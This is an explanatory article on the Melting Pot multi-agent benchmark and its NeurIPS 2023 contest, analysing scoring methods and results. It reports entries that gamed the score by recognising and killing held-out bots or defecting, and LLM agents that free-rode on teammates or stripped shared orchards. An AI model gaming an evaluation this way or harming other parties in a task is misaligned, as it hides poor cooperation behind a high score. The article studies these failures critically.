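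The random agent did far worse than either, with a large negative score. It presumably collected few coins while its partner took many of the coins in its colour. This stretched the scale downwards. With invented numbers, if the random agent gets −100 and the best agent in the comparison gets 10, an agent with a raw score of 0 gets

$$\frac{0 - (-100)}{10 - (-100)} \approx 0.91$$

The trained agents duly appeared to do well. When Agapiou and colleagues watched them play, they found that none had learned to cooperate.

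The Coins score would not measure cooperation even if its scale were accurate, because the focal agent scores highest by defecting in three of the seven scenarios. Those three use bots that always cooperate, bots that always defect, or a mixture of both. In the other four, the bot retaliates against a player who takes the wrong coins, so cooperating scores highest.

### Later results against the held-out bots

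Some later researchers have tested new methods on the official version 2.0 scenarios. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, tried to train agents that cooperate without letting others exploit them. Their method changes how an agent judges its own actions. The "advantage" of an action is how much better it turns out than the agent's policy would do on average. For two players, the method replaces the agent's advantage $A^1_t$ at step $t$ with

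$$A^*_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\right)A^2_t$$

where $A^2_t$ is the other player's advantage, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\beta$ sets the weight of the added term. The sum in brackets records how well the interaction has gone for the agent so far. If it is positive, training makes actions that benefit the other player more likely. If it is negative, training makes them less likely. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way learned something close to Tit for Tat.

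Duque and colleagues tested the method in the two scenarios of Commons Harvest: Open, where five focal agents share an orchard with two bots that overharvest. Their agents averaged a normalised score of 1.63, compared with 0.83 for ACB and 0.94 for the best of the other methods. This is a large improvement, but the comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Duque and colleagues used a newer kind of memory network and chose the best of ten training runs, while the figures from Agapiou and colleagues are averages over three. The score also does not measure how the agents treated the bots. Agapiou and colleagues describe the solution to these scenarios as harvesting sparingly and zapping the bots when they get too close to a patch of apples.

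Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, used the language model GPT-4 to control an agent in 30 scenarios from four games. GPT-4 received the rules and a written description of the map, and a conventional program turned its plans into movements. It guessed the other players' strategies in words and used each guess to predict what they would do next. The system kept a value $V$ for each guess and updated it after every prediction:

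$$V \leftarrow V + 0.3\,(r - V)$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. The agent acted on a guess once its value reached 0.7. A guess that starts at zero reaches this threshold after four correct predictions in a row.

The agent beat the earlier methods in three of the four games (a cooking game and two forms of Running With Scissors). In Prisoner's Dilemma it had the best score in five of the ten scenarios, but OPRE did better overall, possibly because OPRE moved around and collected objects more efficiently. Against some bots that began by defecting, the GPT-4 agent defected until they switched to cooperating, and then cooperated too. Leibo and colleagues had found this kind of flexibility missing. However, the agent was told the rules that OPRE had to discover from images, so the comparison is not on equal terms.

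*Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (2024) includes an experiment that mixed agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with two bots from an official Commons Harvest scenario. The bots moved only once for every two moves by an agent, so the scores aren't comparable with official ones. In a separate experiment without bots, agents told to be cooperative earned less than agents told to be selfish. The cooperative agents seemed to equate cooperation with never attacking, even when attacking was the only way to stop another agent from stripping the trees.

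### Later results that use only the substrates

Other researchers have used Melting Pot's games without its tests. Hong (2026), in *One Policy, Infinite NPCs*, used three substrates to study whether an agent's behaviour reveals which written personality it was given. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) replaces the reward in Commons Harvest: Partnership with the goal of collecting at least one apple and never getting zapped.

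*Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026) reports a "normalized return" of 86.2% in Clean Up for the standard algorithm MAPPO. But in each of the three games it reports, the best method gets 100% and the worst gets 0%, so the scale seems to run from the worst method compared to the best. The figures also appear to come from training, not from tests with the held-out bots. The 86.2% is therefore not evidence that MAPPO has nearly solved the Clean Up scenarios.

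The most informative recent results on cooperation come from *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a project Leibo worked on. It extends Clean Up and Commons Harvest with hidden rules, such as which combinations of tools remove which kinds of waste. Each team consisted of five copies of one of eight language models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Each team played five trials on the same map, and the agents could keep notes from one trial to the next.

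To measure how widely a team shared the cleaning, Guo and colleagues calculated

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

where $s_i$ is agent $i$'s share of the team's cleaning. The result is 5 if all five agents clean equally and 1 if one agent does everything. For nearly every model it fell over the trials. The agents' notes suggest why: having seen others clean, some decided that they could leave the work to them. In the harvesting game, every team ate the last apple before the trial was over. Claude Opus 5.5 kept its orchard going longest, by waiting for apples to regrow, but from the third trial on almost all its agents concluded that the others would take whatever they left.

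Guo and colleagues also put five different models in one team. These agents did meet unfamiliar players, but those were rival entrants, as in Axelrod's tournaments, rather than a fixed set of bots. In the cleaning game, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while two of the other models almost stopped. The team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's own. But Claude earned far less than it had among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. In the harvesting game, Claude stopped leaving apples to regrow, and the mixed team stripped the orchard as quickly as the other models' teams had.

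## How the NeurIPS 2023 contest used the suite and what it found

The Melting Pot Contest ran from August to November 2023 as part of the NeurIPS conference. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation, organized it with researchers from MIT and Google DeepMind. AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, handled the submissions and the leaderboard.

The organizers wanted to promote "cooperative intelligence", which Trivedi and colleagues define as how well an agent can achieve its goals while also promoting social welfare, across many environments and many kinds of other agents. By social welfare they mean the total reward of all players, including bots. The organizers also wanted to favour skills that help mainly with cooperation, because many social skills can also do harm. For example, an agent that can make a credible commitment to a peaceful agreement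 may also be able to make a credible threat.

To put a number on cooperative intelligence, they used the average focal per-capita return:

$$CI(F) = \int \bar{R}(F(\mathcal{M}) \mid S)\, dP(S)$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the return in scenario $S$ of the population that training method $F$ produces for substrate $\mathcal{M}$, and $P$ sets how much each scenario counts. The definition includes the bots' rewards in social welfare, but the formula omits them.

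The organizers tried to make up for this by choosing scenarios in which an agent can achieve its goals while promoting social welfare. The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement, *Melting Pot Contest 2023*, went further and told entrants that agents must cooperate to get a high return. This was not true of every scenario. In one of the public scenarios, an agent visits a group of unconditional cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma and can get a higher return by defecting.

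### What the contest kept and what it added

The contest used four substrates from version 2.0:

- Clean Up (7 players): the game of the orchard and the polluted river.
- Allelopathic Harvest: Open (16 players): players prefer different colours of berry but gain from planting the same one.
- Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena (8 players): players collect green objects to cooperate or red ones to defect, then seek out someone to play against.
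- Territory: Rooms (9 players): each player starts in its own room and earns rewards from the walls it has claimed. Players can also break through walls and zap one another out of the game for good.

The organizers also kept the suite's main score, its resident and visitor modes and its way of making bots. Their main addition was a set of 51 new scenarios that they hid until after the contest. Anyone can download the suite's official bots, so nothing but their own restraint prevents researchers from training on them. The organizers gave entrants 22 public scenarios to use however they liked. The hidden scenarios varied the public ones, for instance by changing the number of focal agents or mixing bots that reciprocate with bots that follow a convention.

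The contest had three phases:

| | Development | Practice generalization | Final evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 22 public | 12 held-out | all 51 held-out |
| Episodes per scenario | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| Submissions | 2 a day | 2 a day | up to 3 earlier ones |
| Teams | 73 | 23 | 23 |
| Teams above the best baseline | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The practice phase made the final test somewhat less secret. AIcrowd told entrants that the practice scenarios would resemble those in the final, but according to Trivedi and colleagues, the organizers drew all 12 from the final 51. For ten days, teams could therefore adjust their agents using scores from nearly a quarter of the final test. They never had access to the bots, and the other 39 scenarios were new to them.

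Two rules turned out to matter a great deal. Entrants could produce their agents by any method, including methods without learning. Agents could not send messages, but they could signal to one another through actions other players could see.

### How one game can carry an average

AIcrowd normalised the score in each scenario so that the best baseline from version 2.0 scored 1, with no upper limit for entries. It then averaged the scores within each substrate and took the mean of the four substrate averages.

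Suppose a team scores 2.5 in one substrate and 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 in the others (invented numbers). Its final score is

$$\frac{2.5 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.7}{4} = 1.2$$

This team would rank above the best baseline despite scoring below it in three games out of four. It would also rank above a team that scored 1.1 in every game. Very high normalised scores are easiest to get in games where all the baselines did badly, because the gap between the worst and best baselines is small, so a modest gain in reward becomes a large gain in normalised score.

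### The results

The contest attracted over 600 participants in more than 100 teams. Of the 23 teams in the final, 8 scored above 1. The leading teams' 95% confidence intervals barely overlapped, so their order is probably not due to chance variation between episodes.

Trivedi and colleagues also checked whether a few extreme results had decided the ranking. They recalculated the scores with the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. The ranking stayed the same, but the teams' scores were much closer together. This makes the ranking by focal return more credible, but it isn't evidence that the higher-ranked teams' agents were more cooperative.

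The top two teams did very well in a few substrates and very badly in others. When Trivedi and colleagues estimated the strengths of eight entries, the winning entry ranked last at the prisoner's dilemma, and an entry from a low-placed team ranked first at Allelopathic Harvest.

Two of the 51 scenarios were faulty. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of dm-meltingpot*, one Clean Up scenario used the wrong bot and one Territory scenario was an exact copy of another. The developers listed both faults when they published the contest scenarios in June 2024, and in a later release they replaced the bot and deleted the copy. The duplicate gave one Territory scenario double weight in that substrate's average, but two faults among 51 scenarios are unlikely to have changed the overall findings.

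### The winning entry

The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each game and used no learning. Trivedi and colleagues do not name the team, but their description fits Marlshmallows, whose rules appear in the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*.

In Territory, each Marlshmallows agent opened with a fixed sequence of turns and shots from its "claiming beam", which players use to claim walls. A neighbour that did not perform the same sequence had to be a bot. An agent could usually see only four of the eight other players at the start, so two agents that met later fired the beam to identify themselves. Bots use the beam too, so the agents also counted each player's shots. An agent needed to signal at most once to each of the eight others, so anyone who fired more than eight times had to be a bot.

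After telling friends from strangers, the agents took over any walls that were unclaimed or belonged to bots. From step 70 they broke into other rooms to find more walls. They attacked any bot they could reach, planning a route that avoided the squares it could hit and taking advantage of the delay between its shots. An agent that was injured or had just fired retreated as far as it could.

Keeping the bots secret did not protect against this strategy, because the agents did not need information about how unfamiliar players would behave, as long as those players did not use the signal. The agents generalized very well to unfamiliar players, but they did so by identifying and attacking them.

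The team's Clean Up rules were more constructive. They let identical agents divide the work during an episode, which the selfish learning agents in DeepMind's experiments had failed to do. The agents first lined up along the west wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners, and the others ate apples for the rest of the episode. Any agent that had not reached the wall became an extra cleaner. A cleaner left for the orchard if it had seen no pollution for 20 steps or had recently seen enough other players in the water. It went back when it had seen no apples for 3 steps.

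In the prisoner's dilemma, the winning entry's agents collected red objects if they could see any, and green ones otherwise. Red means defection, so the agents favoured defection in a contest on cooperative intelligence. The entry's rules for this game also gave them no way to recognise one another, so they would often have defected against their own teammates. This may be why the entry did so badly in this game.

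Trivedi and colleagues attribute the success of hand-written rules to how easy they were to improve. The team could watch its agents play, find a weakness and fix it, and the games were simple enough for a person to understand. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that learning would have an advantage in more complicated games, which seems reasonable, but the contest did not test this. The result also did not show that learning had reached its limits, since the people writing the rules already knew how the games worked.

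### The learning-based entries

Other teams beat the baselines with reinforcement learning, but they also relied heavily on their own knowledge of the games. They used most of this knowledge for reward shaping, which means giving agents extra rewards during training for behaviour that the designer thinks will help.

In Clean Up, for instance, whenever any agent ate an apple, the team Tess-v1 rewarded the agents that had cleaned during the previous ten steps. MeltingTeam, another leading entrant, gave every agent the group's average reward, plus a bonus for each patch of pollution it removed. The team kept the bonus below the value of an apple so that agents would not treat cleaning as the goal.

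Some of these teams designed their agents to be aggressive. In Territory, Tess-v1 gave its agents a reward of 0.75 for capturing a wall and 1 for killing another player. The team rookie combined learning with hand-written strategies. Its agents identified one another by how they painted the walls at the start, then tried to take over other players' territory.

MeltingTeam believed the ideal strategy in the prisoner's dilemma was to cooperate with its own agents and defect against the bots. Its agents could not easily use images to tell the two apart, so the team trained them to cooperate with everyone, including the bots.

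In Allelopathic Harvest, the team rookie wanted its agents to turn blue, an unpopular colour, so that they could recognise one another. But the team had confused the codes for red and blue and did not notice until the last day. It scored poorly in that game.

### What happened to the bots, and the organizers' lessons

Trivedi and colleagues compared the focal agents' rewards with the bots' rewards for the top 12 teams. Teams with high focal returns often left the bots with low ones, and the problem was especially severe among hand-written entries. Videos showed focal agents coordinating against outsiders. In one Territory episode, two focal agents killed the only bot and then shared the territory.

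Some coordination of this kind did not harm the bots. In one Clean Up scenario, the bots would clean if a focal agent started. Some teams' agents lined up to recognise one another, cleaned until the bots joined in, and then switched permanently to eating apples. The bots were left to do the cleaning, but the river stayed clean and apples grew for everyone.

The organizers drew three lessons:

1. They had assumed that learning agents would not exploit the difference between focal agents and bots, and had not allowed for people writing rules to do it.
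2. They should have ranked teams on each substrate separately, so that no one could win by excelling in only a few. They also suspected that the final scenarios had been too similar to the public ones.
3. They should have used several measures of social welfare, which would have done more to prevent antisocial behaviour.

The last of these addresses the problem most directly. Ranking teams separately on each substrate would have shown the winner's weakness in the prisoner's dilemma, but a team could still have come first in Territory by killing the bots. Counting the bots' rewards would have lowered the score for that strategy and brought the scoring closer to the organizers' own definition of cooperative intelligence.

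### A second look at the scores

In September 2025, Marko Tešić and four others, all of whom had worked on the contest report, published *Beyond the high score*, a reanalysis of the results. They wanted to know which abilities contributed to each entry's score. Their data covered 26 submissions in the 51 final scenarios, with 80 episodes per scenario for most submissions and 20 for eight weaker ones.

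The organizers had labelled each scenario with the cooperative abilities it demanded, using 16 yes-or-no labels. Some labels were redundant. "Partner choice", "time pressure" and "ostracism", for example, applied to exactly the same scenarios. Tešić and colleagues removed the duplicates and any label not associated with lower scores, reasoning that a real demand should make a scenario harder. Seven labels remained: reciprocity, forgiveness, teaching, following conventions, dealing with newcomers, visiting and time pressure.

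They then fitted a statistical model to each submission separately. For scenario $i$ and ability $j$, the model has

$$\lambda_{i,j} = (1-\delta_{i,j})\,\rho + \delta_{i,j}\,\theta_j, \qquad \Lambda_i = \prod_{j=1}^{7}\lambda_{i,j}$$

Here $\delta_{i,j}$ is 1 if the scenario requires the ability and 0 otherwise, and $\theta_j$ is the submission's estimated level of that ability. The "base chance" $\rho$ replaces $\theta_j$ when the scenario does not require the ability. The product $\Lambda_i$ is the predicted score, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the model multiplies the seven terms, strength in one ability cannot fully make up for weakness in another.

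For the top team's best submission, the base chance was 0.837 and the estimate for reciprocity was 0.416. Its predicted score in a scenario with none of the seven demands is 0.837⁷, or about 0.29. If reciprocity is the only demand, the predicted score is 0.837⁶ × 0.416, or about 0.14, which is about half as high.

Higher-scoring submissions tended to have a higher base chance. Some lower-scoring submissions had higher estimates than the leaders for reciprocity, following conventions and dealing with newcomers. Tešić and colleagues conclude that the leading teams plausibly gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation. They found this pattern in the hand-written winner and in several learning-based entries.

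This agrees with the videos and the bots' rewards, but it is weaker evidence than it may appear. Some of the labels apply to only a few scenarios, so the estimates for those abilities are uncertain. Because the labels are sparse, the base chance also enters most of the predictions, and a submission with a high average score would tend to get a high base chance anyway. A scenario with none of the seven demands may still require a kind of cooperation covered by one of the discarded labels. The model also omits the substrate, so it cannot separate skill at uncooperative tasks from skill at a particular game. Tešić and colleagues acknowledge the sparse labels and the missing substrates, and recommend better labelling in future contests.

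### The 2024 Concordia contest

Many of the same organizers ran a successor at NeurIPS 2024, in which agents based on language models dealt with one another in written stories about haggling, strikes, alliances and choosing a pub. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest, which kept the split between substrate and background population and the resident and visitor modes. Every entrant had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and could change only the program around it. The organizers replaced the baseline range with each scenario's theoretical minimum and maximum, so a weak baseline could no longer inflate a score. They ranked the 25 teams by Elo, a rating system based on head-to-head comparisons, and decided the winner by having the top agents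 play one another. They also tried to design most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding gains for both sides. The average score was 0.426 out of 1, and only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline agent. Scores were lower where a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several entrants reported that their agents had scored much higher in the development phase than in the final, which suggests that these agents were fitted too closely to the public scenarios.
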